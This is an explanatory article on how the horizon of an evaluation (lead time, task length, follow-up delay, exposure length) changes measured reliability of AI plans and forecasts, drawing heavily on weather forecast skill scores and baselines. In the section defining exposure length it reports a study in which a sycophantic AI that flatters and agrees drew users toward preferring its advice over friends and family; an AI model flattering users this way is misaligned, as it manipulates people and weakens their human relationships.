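# How the evaluation horizon changes the measured reliability of AI advice and plans

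## What an evaluation horizon is and how forecasts are scored

An evaluation horizon is the span of time or work over which an evaluator scores an output, such as a forecast, a plan or a piece of advice. Every test of an AI system has one, even if the testers didn't choose it, and a system can look reliable over one horizon but not another. Meteorologists, who faced this problem long before AI researchers did, score forecasts separately for each distance into the future and compare them with a simple guess. People who evaluate AI have borrowed several of their tools.

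The verdict on a research plan can change with the horizon. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared ideas for natural language processing projects written by human experts with ideas written by an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers first scored the written ideas from 1 to 10. For expected effectiveness, the AI's ideas averaged 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83. Then 43 researchers were each randomly assigned one idea and had three months to carry it out, spending 103 hours on average. New reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects. The AI's ideas now averaged 4.13 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.78.

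The evidence that the AI's ideas lost their lead after three months of work is stronger than the evidence that the human ideas overtook them. The AI's ideas lost 1.88 points and the human ideas 0.05, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant if each idea counts once. It is significant only if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, and several reviews of the same project are hardly independent.

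### Four kinds of horizon

"Over months" can mean at least four different things.

*Lead time* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is for. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had language models run a simulated software company for 500 days. Each simulated week, they asked the model how much cash the company would hold four weeks later, so those forecasts had a lead time of four weeks.

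*Task length* is the size of a job given to an agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) measures it in steps, defining a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions the task requires. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, measures it by how long the task takes a human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and times them. On tasks that take a skilled professional between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

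*Follow-up delay* is the time between giving advice or a plan and measuring its result. It was zero when reviewers scored the research ideas on paper and about three months when they scored the finished projects.

*Exposure length* is how long, or over how many uses, someone observes a system's behaviour while it runs. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks discussing personal matters with an AI or, in a control group, without one. Among those given a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees, the gap between wanting advice from the AI and wanting it from friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than among those given a neutral AI. The shift appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so a shorter study would also have found it but could not have shown that it lasted.

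Follow-up delay and exposure length are easy to confuse because many trials lengthen both. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month of conversations with AI that either sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more than the other did. This boost shrank over repeated conversations. The shrinkage is an effect of exposure, since the delay before each mood reading stayed the same. The month of conversations also produced no gain in psychosocial health, but this result doesn't separate the effects of exposure and delay. Separating them would require giving people a single conversation and measuring their health a month later.

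A system can do well on one kind of horizon and badly on another. In the simulated company, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast fairly well, and its early forecasts of cash four weeks ahead had much smaller errors than those of three weaker models. But one of its three 500-day runs ended in bankruptcy, at about day 134 judging by the average survival time that Chen and colleagues report. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but they show that a good score at a four-week lead time does not guarantee survival over a long run. GPT-5.5 started with $1 million and at one point held $6.58 million, but its best completed run finished with $33,260.

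A shorter horizon can also make models perform worse. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days and told the models so, every model they tried finished with less cash than it started with. Over 500 days, three models finished with more in their best runs. A likely reason is that the company pays for development and advertising immediately, while the revenue arrives weeks later.

A test at one horizon can also miss differences that appear only at a longer one. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in charge of a simulated startup for a year, and the models' average funds diverged only after about 60 days. Evaluators could catch this by plotting performance against the horizon, but most benchmarks give a success rate at just one fixed horizon, according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026).

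### What a horizon is not

Task length is not the time that the AI itself spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. What the measure captures, in the wording of METR (2026), is the "serial human labor" that AI can replace. The length of an agent's log is a poor guide as well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the horizon that a task requires from the one that a run realizes: repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty, so a long log may be a sign of trouble. Nor does repetition make a task longer. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. (As an exposure length, on the other hand, a thousand problems is a lot.)

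Context length is different from task length. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that it can process in one call. *You don't need long context* (2026) puts the usual window of frontier models at roughly 256,000 tokens or more, and calls a context long when it approaches a significant fraction of that size. A model can do a long task with a short window. In the year-long startup simulation, a run took hundreds of turns, but He and colleagues let each model see only its last 20 turns and a notepad that it kept for itself. Finding a few facts in ten million words involves a huge input, but it is not a long task in METR's sense, because many workers could split the text between them.

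The time since a model's training data ended can also be mistaken for lead time. If the data end on 31 December and a user asks on 1 June about an event on 1 July, the lead time is one month. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) describes a weather forecast with a 48-hour lead time as one that uses information up to 48 hours before the observation. An AI that can search the web can similarly use information up to 1 June. Without search or fresh information from the user, its newest facts are six months older than the event, which may explain a poor score at a one-month lead time, so an evaluator needs to record both the lead time and the time since the training data ended.

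Forecasts also differ in the period over which the outcome is averaged. On 1 June, a forecaster can predict the temperature on 1 July or the mean temperature for all of July. Both targets begin a month away, but the mean may be easier to predict because it smooths out daily swings. Similarly, an AI may find it easier to predict a shop's average weekly sales over a quarter than its sales in a single week.

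### Calibration and dependability

"Reliability" has two meanings, and the difference matters when comparing evaluation horizons. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists that maintains a guide to scoring forecasts, uses the word to mean agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. Statisticians call this calibration, which is a less confusing name.

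Engineers mean something broader, namely how far one can depend on a system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, split it into four parts:

- consistency, whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, whether it copes with faults and reworded instructions;
- predictability, whether its stated confidence tells the user when it will fail;
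- safety, how often it breaks constraints and how much harm follows.

Calibration is one of the twelve metrics and falls under predictability. An agent that fails 40% of the time and correctly puts its chance of success at 60% is calibrated, but few people would depend on it.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell the user nothing new. If it rains in a city on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. Bröcker makes the general point that the long-run frequency of an event is always a calibrated forecast of it.

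*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) includes a simulation of weather forecasting. In each round, the computer draws the current state of the atmosphere from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the weather from a normal distribution centred on that state, again with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows the state and centres the forecast on it. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the state and always forecasts the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds, both passed a standard calibration check, but they differed in sharpness, the narrowness of the forecast distribution.

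As lead time grows and less information is available, an honest forecaster moves towards the base rate and can stay calibrated. A plot of calibration against lead time could therefore be flat even as the forecasts lose any information beyond the base rate.

### The scores

To see the loss, one needs a score that also rewards information. For events that either happen or do not, the usual choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

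Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability, yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster gets 0. The score is strictly proper, so forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Bröcker shows that the expected score under any strictly proper rule equals the uncertainty of the event itself, minus a reward for separating likelier cases from less likely ones (resolution), plus a penalty for poor calibration.

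For quantities such as a temperature or a cash balance, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits it to Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and defines it as

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of a result of x or less, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the result was x or less and 0 otherwise. The integrand is the Brier score for the question "will it be x or less?", and the integral adds these scores over every possible x. Lower scores are again better. By the formula for normal distributions, the ideal simulated forecaster has an expected CRPS of 0.564 and the climatological one 0.798, so the CRPS distinguishes between them.

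Neither score means much alone, because some things are easy to forecast. If an event happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who always gives 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks superb. The skill score corrects for this by comparing the forecast with a baseline:

skill score = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

The baseline may be climatology (the long-run base rate) or persistence (a forecast of no change). A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse. The ideal forecaster has a skill of 1 − 0.564/0.798, or 0.29, relative to the climatological forecaster. In *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) compute the ratio separately at each lead time, which gives a curve of skill against lead time.

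### A worked example

Suppose an AI forecasts whether each of ten deliveries will be late, once a month before and once the day before. Five turn out late, so the baseline forecasts 50% for every delivery and has a Brier score of 0.25. Both times, the AI gives five deliveries an 80% chance of being late and the other five a 20% chance. In the day-ahead forecasts, four of the deliveries given 80% are late, and one of those given 20%. The month-ahead forecasts sort the deliveries less well, with three late in the 80% group and two in the 20% group.

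| Forecasts | Late in the higher group | Late in the lower group | Brier score | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day before, 80% or 20% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Month before, 80% or 20% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| Month before, 60% or 40% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

In the first row, eight forecasts miss by 0.2 and two by 0.8, so the Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. In the second row, six miss by 0.2 and four by 0.8, which gives 0.28. The AI states the same confidence at both lead times, but its score is better than the baseline in the first row and worse in the second.

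The three-part split explains why. A day ahead, the score is 0.25 for uncertainty minus 0.09 for resolution, with no calibration penalty. A month ahead, resolution falls to 0.01 and overconfidence adds a penalty of 0.04. The last row keeps the same month-ahead sorting but uses perfectly calibrated probabilities. This removes the penalty, but skill is still only 0.04 because the forecasts contain little information that far ahead.

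In practice, ten deliveries would be too few to show whether the AI or the baseline forecasts better. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, shows that skill scores are biased in small samples. If two equally good forecasters make normally distributed errors, as in one of his cases, the expected skill of one against the other over N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2). With ten forecasts that is −0.25, which is lower than the AI's −0.12 a month ahead. Wheatcroft also objects that a skill of 1 is often unattainable, because some uncertainty is beyond any forecaster's control. He prefers the plain difference between the two scores. In this example, the difference is 0.03 in the baseline's favour a month ahead and 0.09 in the AI's favour a day ahead.

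## How weather forecasts lose skill with lead time

Weather services issue forecasts every day and soon find out what happened, so they can measure skill from a hundred or more cases. To draw a lead-time skill curve, they group many forecasts of the same quantity, such as the temperature over Europe, by lead time. They score the one-day forecasts against observations, then the two-day forecasts, and so on, and plot the average score against lead time. They also score a baseline, usually climatology, because it needs no information about today's weather.

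Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, made such curves for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using 107 32-day forecasts that began on Mondays and Thursdays between July 2012 and July 2013. Each forecast was an ensemble, a set of 51 runs of a physical model of the atmosphere from slightly different starting states. The spread of the runs gives a probability distribution, which the CRPS can score. For climatology, they used 100 sequences of real weather from the same time of year in 20 earlier years. They compared the forecasts and the climatology with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a model, and averaged the CRPS at each lead time over all forecasts and map grid points.

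Studies of AI weather models often plot the anomaly correlation instead. This is the correlation, across the map, between forecast and observed departures from normal. By convention, a forecast counts as useful while this correlation stays above 0.6.

### Why errors grow and then level off

A forecast starts from a slightly wrong estimate of the atmosphere's state, because instruments are imperfect and leave gaps. The atmosphere is chaotic, so this error grows, at first by a roughly constant factor each day. It stops growing when the forecast differs from the real weather about as much as one random day differs from another in the same season.

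Suppose the initial error is 1% of that ceiling and small errors double every two days. A simple formula for growth towards a ceiling (the logistic curve) gives the error after t days, as a percentage of the ceiling:

error = 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 2^(−t/2))

| Lead time in days | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error, % of ceiling | 1 | 4 | 14 | 39 | 72 | 91 |

Halving the initial error delays the whole curve by one doubling time, or two days. Even cutting the initial error to a tenth delays the curve by less than seven days.

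A single forecast becomes worse than climatology well before its error reaches the ceiling. Its mean squared error eventually reaches twice the variance of the weather, as Buizza and Leutbecher explain, while always forecasting the seasonal average gives a mean squared error equal to the variance. In the example, the single forecast becomes worse than climatology on about day 16, when its root-mean-square error reaches 71% (1/√2) of the ceiling. An ensemble can stay useful for longer because its runs spread out as the uncertainty grows.

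The example also assumes that all errors grow at the same rate. In the real atmosphere, an error in a thunderstorm grows much faster than one in a continent-sized weather system, and it then spreads to larger scales. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, four days to reach the medium-sized ones from the scale below, two days for the step before that, and so on. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, which never exceeds 16 days, however small the scale at which the error begins. Better instruments remove only the earliest and shortest steps. Meteorologists call this limit the butterfly effect, although many people use the name for chaos in general.

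### Where the two-week limit came from

One of two arguments for the two-week limit on forecasts came from how fast errors grow. In 1966, Charney and colleagues reported that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. Given the size of initial errors at the time, this implied a limit of about two weeks. An error that starts at about an eighth of its maximum size reaches that maximum after three doublings, or 15 days. Better measurements would extend this kind of limit by making the initial error smaller.

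In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts have a time limit that no improvement in measurement could overcome. Using a simplified two-dimensional equation in which small-scale errors grow faster, he estimated a limit of 16.8 days for one configuration. Vonich and Hakim (2026) note in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* that the equation was later criticized for leaving out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed storms outside the tropics. Lorenz later acknowledged the problem.

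Estimates of the error doubling time fell as models improved, from five days to three in 1969, two in 1982 and 1.5 in 2002. How long a forecast stays useful depends on the size of the initial error and the model's faults as well as on how fast errors grow, so a shorter doubling time does not necessarily mean a shorter limit. Simmons and Hollingsworth, who made the 2002 estimate, still found evidence of skill up to about three weeks ahead after correcting the model's average errors.

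### The forecast skill horizon

Buizza and Leutbecher define the forecast skill horizon as the lead time at which the ensemble's average CRPS is no longer significantly lower than climatology's, using a 99% threshold. For values at a single moment and grid point, the horizon averaged 16 to 23 days. They then smoothed the maps to remove small features, averaged the weather over several days, or did both.

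The table gives some of the horizons in days. "North" means north of 20°N, and the pressure levels of 850, 500 and 200 hPa are roughly 1.5, 5.5 and 12 km up. A ">" means skill lasted beyond the longest lead time that could be checked.

| Quantity | Fine detail, one moment | Smoothed to about 3,000 km, one moment | Fine detail, eight-day mean | Smoothed, eight-day mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
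| Height of the 500 hPa level, north | 21 | 23 | 26 | >28 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa, north | 23 | >32 | >28 | >28 |
| West–east wind at 850 hPa, north | 17 | 27.5 | 23 | >28 |
| Temperature at 200 hPa, tropics | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

Averaging usually lengthens the forecast horizon because it smooths out small, fast features, which become unpredictable first. Across the quantities and regions studied, each extra day of averaging added about half a day. The last row of the table is an exception, with almost no gain.

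Part of the gain from averaging could be an artefact, because Buizza and Leutbecher count the lead time of an eight-day mean to the middle of the eight days, so the mean includes some earlier days that are easier to forecast. To check this, they compared the skill of the forecast mean with the average skill of the separate forecasts within the same window. The forecast mean was significantly better, so the easier days don't explain all of the gain.

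A forecasting system therefore has a separate horizon for each quantity at each resolution. ECMWF could forecast low-level wind about 17 days ahead at single points in the north, and much further ahead when the same wind was smoothed over 3,000 km.

The horizon also depends on how the evaluator processes the forecasts. For eight-day mean temperature at 850 hPa in the tropics, the raw forecasts had a horizon of 6.5 days. The horizon rose to more than 28 days after Buizza and Leutbecher subtracted the model's average error, estimated from forecasts for earlier years.

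Testing the same system on fewer forecasts can also shorten its measured horizon. For the 500 hPa height in the north, the horizon was 21 or 22 days with all 107 forecasts but only 18.5 days with 28 forecasts spread over the year. This is probably because a small advantage over climatology is harder to establish with fewer cases.

These figures describe what one system could do in 2012–13, not the most that any forecaster could achieve (the predictability limit). A system's useful lead time can grow quickly. ECMWF's forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of cloud and rain that travels east around the tropics, gained about one day of useful lead time a year from 2004 and reached about 27 days in 2013.

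Researchers often estimate the limit of predictability with twin experiments. They run a model twice from almost identical states and treat one run as the truth, so the model is perfect and only the initial difference matters. In the experiments that Vonich and Hakim review, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. But a twin experiment gives the atmosphere's limit only if errors grow in the model as they do in reality. Buizza and Leutbecher mention a 2008 estimate by Kleeman of about 45 days for the middle latitudes, based on a coarse model and a different criterion, the point at which the forecast distribution becomes the same as climatology. They add that slow changes in the ocean can shift the odds of different weather for months.

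### Accurate forecasts past 30 days, made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim instead studied the limit by searching for starting states that lead to good long forecasts. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as the next input. Since GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to the starting state would affect the forecast error days later.

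They did this for 732 starting times, two a day throughout 2020. For each one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. At first they fitted only two days of weather, then extended the window three days at a time to 14 days. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case.

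When the window was extended to 32 days for 61 of the dates, the anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant for 33. The nudges were about as large as typical errors in starting states.

This shows that for each of those dates there was a plausible starting state from which GraphCast followed the real weather for about a month. But Vonich and Hakim needed that month's weather to find the state, and a forecaster on 1 June does not have it. They say that finding such states in real time remains an open problem. When they added the average of all 732 corrections to the ordinary starting states, the error fell by only 1–2%, so most of each correction was specific to its date.

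Some of the improvement also comes from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, its error at four days fell by 21%, its largest reduction at any lead time, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The 21% may understate how much of the correction is not specific to GraphCast, because Pangu-Weather uses the adjusted state from only one of the two times that GraphCast uses, and the states had to be converted to a finer grid.

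The forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather stayed more accurate than ordinary ones until about day 30. The fitting kept them close to the real weather on day 14, and they stayed ahead after that because they entered the third week with a small error. In the 32-day fits, the error on day 15 was about the same as an ordinary forecast's error on day 5.

Vonich and Hakim also define the limit differently, as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the error. The traditional limit is the time it takes for nearly identical states to become as different as random ones. A 30-day limit by their definition and a two-week limit by the traditional one could both be true, since one starting state may lead to the right weather on day 30 even if no measurement could distinguish it from neighbouring states that lead to different weather.

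### AI models and the missing butterfly effect

Whether the result applies to the real atmosphere depends partly on how errors grow in GraphCast. In a twin experiment, Vonich and Hakim added tiny random changes to the model's starting states. After day 3 the errors doubled about once a day, so the model is chaotic, but it lacked the initial burst of small-scale growth found in detailed physical models. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this may not be a defect, because if forecasts can follow the real weather for a month without the burst, small-scale errors may have little influence on large-scale weather.

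Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (August 2026) offer a different explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The data used to train AI weather models describe the atmosphere at widely spaced points and times, and leave out most of the small, fast processes. They argue that the models learn the average effect of these processes on large-scale weather, but not the rapid error growth the processes cause. This would explain both why the models forecast so well and why they fail to reproduce the butterfly effect.

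They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a simple system of equations with 8 slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. They trained 12 networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. The network trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. The network trained on all the variables at the shortest interval came close to reproducing it, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

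Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its four versions step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version kept its anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.3 days, and small errors in it grew slowly. In the 1-hour version, tiny errors grew much as they do in a physical model, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

The Pangu-Weather comparison is not conclusive by itself, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds its own error. The Lorenz 96 tests help separate the two explanations. In those tests, networks that received only the slow variables still mostly missed the butterfly effect at the shortest time step, so missing small-scale detail can hide the effect even when the steps are short.

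Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the missing growth is an advantage for predicting large-scale weather days ahead but a flaw for representing the atmosphere's predictability limits. If they are right, a month-long forecast with GraphCast is weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable for a month.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, September 2026) treats the missing growth as a defect. It compares ensembles from four AI models with ECMWF's physical ensemble over five days from a single starting date. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors, and they call for stronger physical constraints. Their evidence for this conclusion is weak, because at scales of about 400 km three of the four models already had about as much spread as ECMWF's ensemble at the first step,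 which left no room for a burst of growth. Only NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid of physical equations and machine learning, began with much less spread and did not catch up.

The cause is also disputed. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, an October review by Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), traces the problem partly to the reanalyses used for training and to the way weather centres estimate starting states. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same gap in networks trained on purely simulated weather, which involves no such estimates, so the reanalysis process may contribute to the gap but is not necessary for it.

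Vonich and Hakim propose running their adjusted starting states in a physical model. If the forecasts still followed the real weather for a month despite the fast growth of small-scale errors, the case for a two-week limit would be much weaker. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the states are partly tailored to GraphCast.

### Rankings that change with lead time

The model that forecasts best at one lead time may not be the best at another. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physical model on 104 storms in the north-west Pacific from 2020 to 2024. On the track of Typhoon Khanun, which made two sharp turns within five days in 2023, Pangu-Weather matched the physical models one to two days ahead but fell behind at longer lead times. Its average error over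 one to five days was 18.8% larger than ECMWF's when both started from ECMWF's data.

That pattern comes from one storm, and results from the wider sample are more mixed. The table shows the range of average track errors across lead times from 6 to 120 hours.

| Type of track | Storms | Pangu-Weather error, km | ECMWF error, km | Pangu-Weather's average difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
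| Ordinary | 83 | 50–245 | 49–277 | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden-turning | 14 | 41–400 | 30–354 | 9.4% larger |
| Looping | 7 | 53–241 | 41–403 | 32.9% smaller |

Track errors generally grow with lead time, so the low end of each range should come from the shortest forecasts. If so, Pangu-Weather was already less accurate at six hours on storms that turned suddenly. On looping storms, of which there were only seven, it would have been less accurate at the shortest lead times and much more accurate at the longest, the opposite of what happened with Khanun.

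At lead times of 10 to 15 days, the ranking of forecasts can depend on the score used. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models on temperatures over land. Only FuXi and ArchesWeather had smaller errors than climatology on average over those lead times, by 8.0% and 5.3% respectively, and both produced blurred maps. When a heatwave may or may not arrive, a forecast between the two outcomes has the lowest expected squared error, even though it matches neither. FuXi uses a separate network for days 10 to 15, and the fine detail in its maps drops sharply when that network takes over.

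During extreme heat, the ranking changed. ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, had the smallest error in the affected regions, while FuXi's error was 30% larger than in its global test. ECMWF's physical model predicted a larger share of the extreme heat than any of the AI models. A user who wants a warning might therefore prefer a model whose average error is larger than climatology's.

Blurring does not fully explain the success of AI models at shorter lead times. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, note that squared error may favour AI models because developers train them to minimise it. When the researchers converted each model's output into probabilities by the same statistical method and scored the results with the CRPS, GraphCast still beat ECMWF's physical model.

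Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma (2026), in *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?*, compared AIFS with three physical models at lead times of one to ten days. AIFS was the most skilful for temperature, rain and wind throughout that range, but its rainfall forecasts became less variable as the lead time grew.

### Three and four weeks ahead

Since August 2025, ECMWF has run the AI Weather Quest, a public test of forecasts at longer lead times. Each week, teams submit real-time forecasts of temperature, pressure and rainfall for days 19–25 and 26–32. They give the probability that each weekly value will fall in each of five ranges.

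Most entries did not beat climatology. Five beat it at both lead times in the first season, September to November 2025, and seven did in the second, December to February (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Weather Quest*). But the number of entries eligible for a full-season score also rose, from 13 to 18 (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026, *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*), so the share that beat climatology hardly changed, from 38% to 39%. The number of skilful models continued to grow over the year, and ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes much of the increase to new entrants. The number of established models with positive skill stayed fairly stable.

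MicroDuet, which uses machine learning to correct the forecasts of ECMWF's physical model, led in both seasons. It beat the ECMWF model significantly for every quantity and at both lead times. The best model that used no physical forecasts showed clear gains only for rainfall, which is also what physical models forecast worst. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the physical models of all six forecasting centres in the comparison did worse than climatology for rainfall.

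AI models that don't use physical forecasts are now roughly level with ECMWF's physical model at these lead times. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) adapted AIFS for forecasts of up to six weeks, partly by lengthening its time step from 6 to 24 hours so fewer errors would accumulate. Over weeks 2 to 6, AIFS-SUBS matched the physical model's skill overall and used about 1/200 as much energy per run, although it ran at a much coarser resolution. Over six months, a version of it in the Quest scored slightly higher than the physical model at both lead times.

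Skill at three to four weeks also varies over time, because it comes largely from slow patterns, such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation, that are active only occasionally. ECMWF saw particularly strong forecasts during recent heatwaves and during the current El Niño–Southern Oscillation event, a slow change in the temperature of the tropical Pacific. A model with almost no average skill over a season may still give useful forecasts in some weeks.

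## How the choice of baseline changes the result

Most of the weather skill figures so far use climatology, the seasonal average, as the baseline. Climatology is easy to beat one day ahead, because even a forecast of "the same as today" is usually much closer, but it is hard to beat three weeks ahead, and most entries in ECMWF's competition failed to do so. With a different baseline, forecasts that seemed to get worse with lead time can seem to get better.

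### Climatology, persistence and a mixture

Suppose the seasonal average is 15°C and today it is 20°C. Climatology forecasts 15°C for every future day, and persistence forecasts 20°C. A mixture of the two starts from the average and adds part of today's departure from it:

mixture forecast = mean + ρ × (today's value − mean)

Here ρ is the correlation between temperatures h days apart. The mixture forecasts 19°C for tomorrow if ρ is 0.8, and 15.5°C for a day late next week if ρ is 0.1.

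Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, derive this formula, and a short version of the argument goes as follows. Measure all values as departures from the mean, in units that make their variance 1. If a forecaster predicts that a share w of today's departure will remain, the expected squared error is

error = 1 − 2wρ + w²

Setting w = 0 gives climatology, which has an error of 1. Setting w = 1 gives persistence, which has an error of 2(1 − ρ), so persistence beats climatology only while ρ is above 0.5. The error is smallest at w = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ².

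When the forecast horizon is so long that current weather no longer correlates with future weather, persistence (assuming conditions stay the same) has √2 times the root-mean-square error of climatology (using the long-term average). A single weather forecast also has this error at long range. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model*, a 2024 paper on a weather model that combines physics with machine learning, therefore counts a forecast as useful only if it beats both persistence and climatology.

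Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, starts from the principle, which forecasters generally accept, that a skill score should use the most accurate simple method as its baseline. Meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when persistence beats climatology, and that a mixture of the two beats both, but this had little effect on how they scored forecasts. Murphy expected the skill scores of many weather forecasts to fall if meteorologists adopted the mixture as the baseline.

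A forecast's skill can fall a lot when the baseline is the mixture rather than climatology or persistence. At ρ = 0.5, climatology and persistence both have an error of 1, and the mixture has an error of 0.75. A forecast with an error of 0.6 then has a skill of 0.4 against climatology or persistence, but 0.2 against the mixture.

### One set of forecasts, opposite trends

Now suppose the correlation shrinks by the same factor r each day, so that after h days it is r^h. Suppose also that today's value contains all the available information about the future, so nobody can beat the mixture. The best possible forecast then has an error of 1 − r^(2h), and its skill is

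against climatology: 1 − (1 − r^(2h)) = r^(2h)

against persistence: 1 − (1 − r^(2h)) ÷ 2(1 − r^h) = (1 − r^h)/2

The second line uses the identity 1 − r^(2h) = (1 − r^h)(1 + r^h). The table gives the results for r = 0.8.

| Lead time in days | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with today | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Error of climatology | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
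| Error of persistence | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| Error of the best forecast | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Its skill against climatology | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Its skill against persistence | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Measured against climatology, the forecaster is good for a day or two and nearly useless after ten, while measured against persistence, the same forecaster is at their best on day 10. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the high scores come mostly from the weakness of the baseline. On day 1, persistence by itself has a skill of 0.60 against climatology, so the best forecast's 0.64 is only slightly more than repeating today's value would score. On day 10, climatology by itself has a skill of 0.44 against persistence, nearly all of the best forecast's 0.45.

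Persistence beats climatology only for about the first three days. If the evaluator uses the stronger of the two at each lead time, the skill rises from 0.10 to about 0.25 just after day 3 and then falls to 0.01. This hump is also an artefact, since it peaks where the two baselines are equally bad. The skill against the mixture is zero at every lead time, because the mixture is the best forecast. So the forecaster knows nothing beyond the long-run average, today's value and how fast the correlation fades. The row of errors is more useful than any of the skill scores to someone who needs to know how far off the forecast is likely to be.

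Real wind speeds behave much like the example. In Nancy, France, Voyant and colleagues found that the correlation decayed roughly exponentially and that the mixture matched or beat the other simple forecasts. At the longest lead time they tested, the root-mean-square error of persistence was 1.39 times that of the mixture, close to the theoretical limit of √2.

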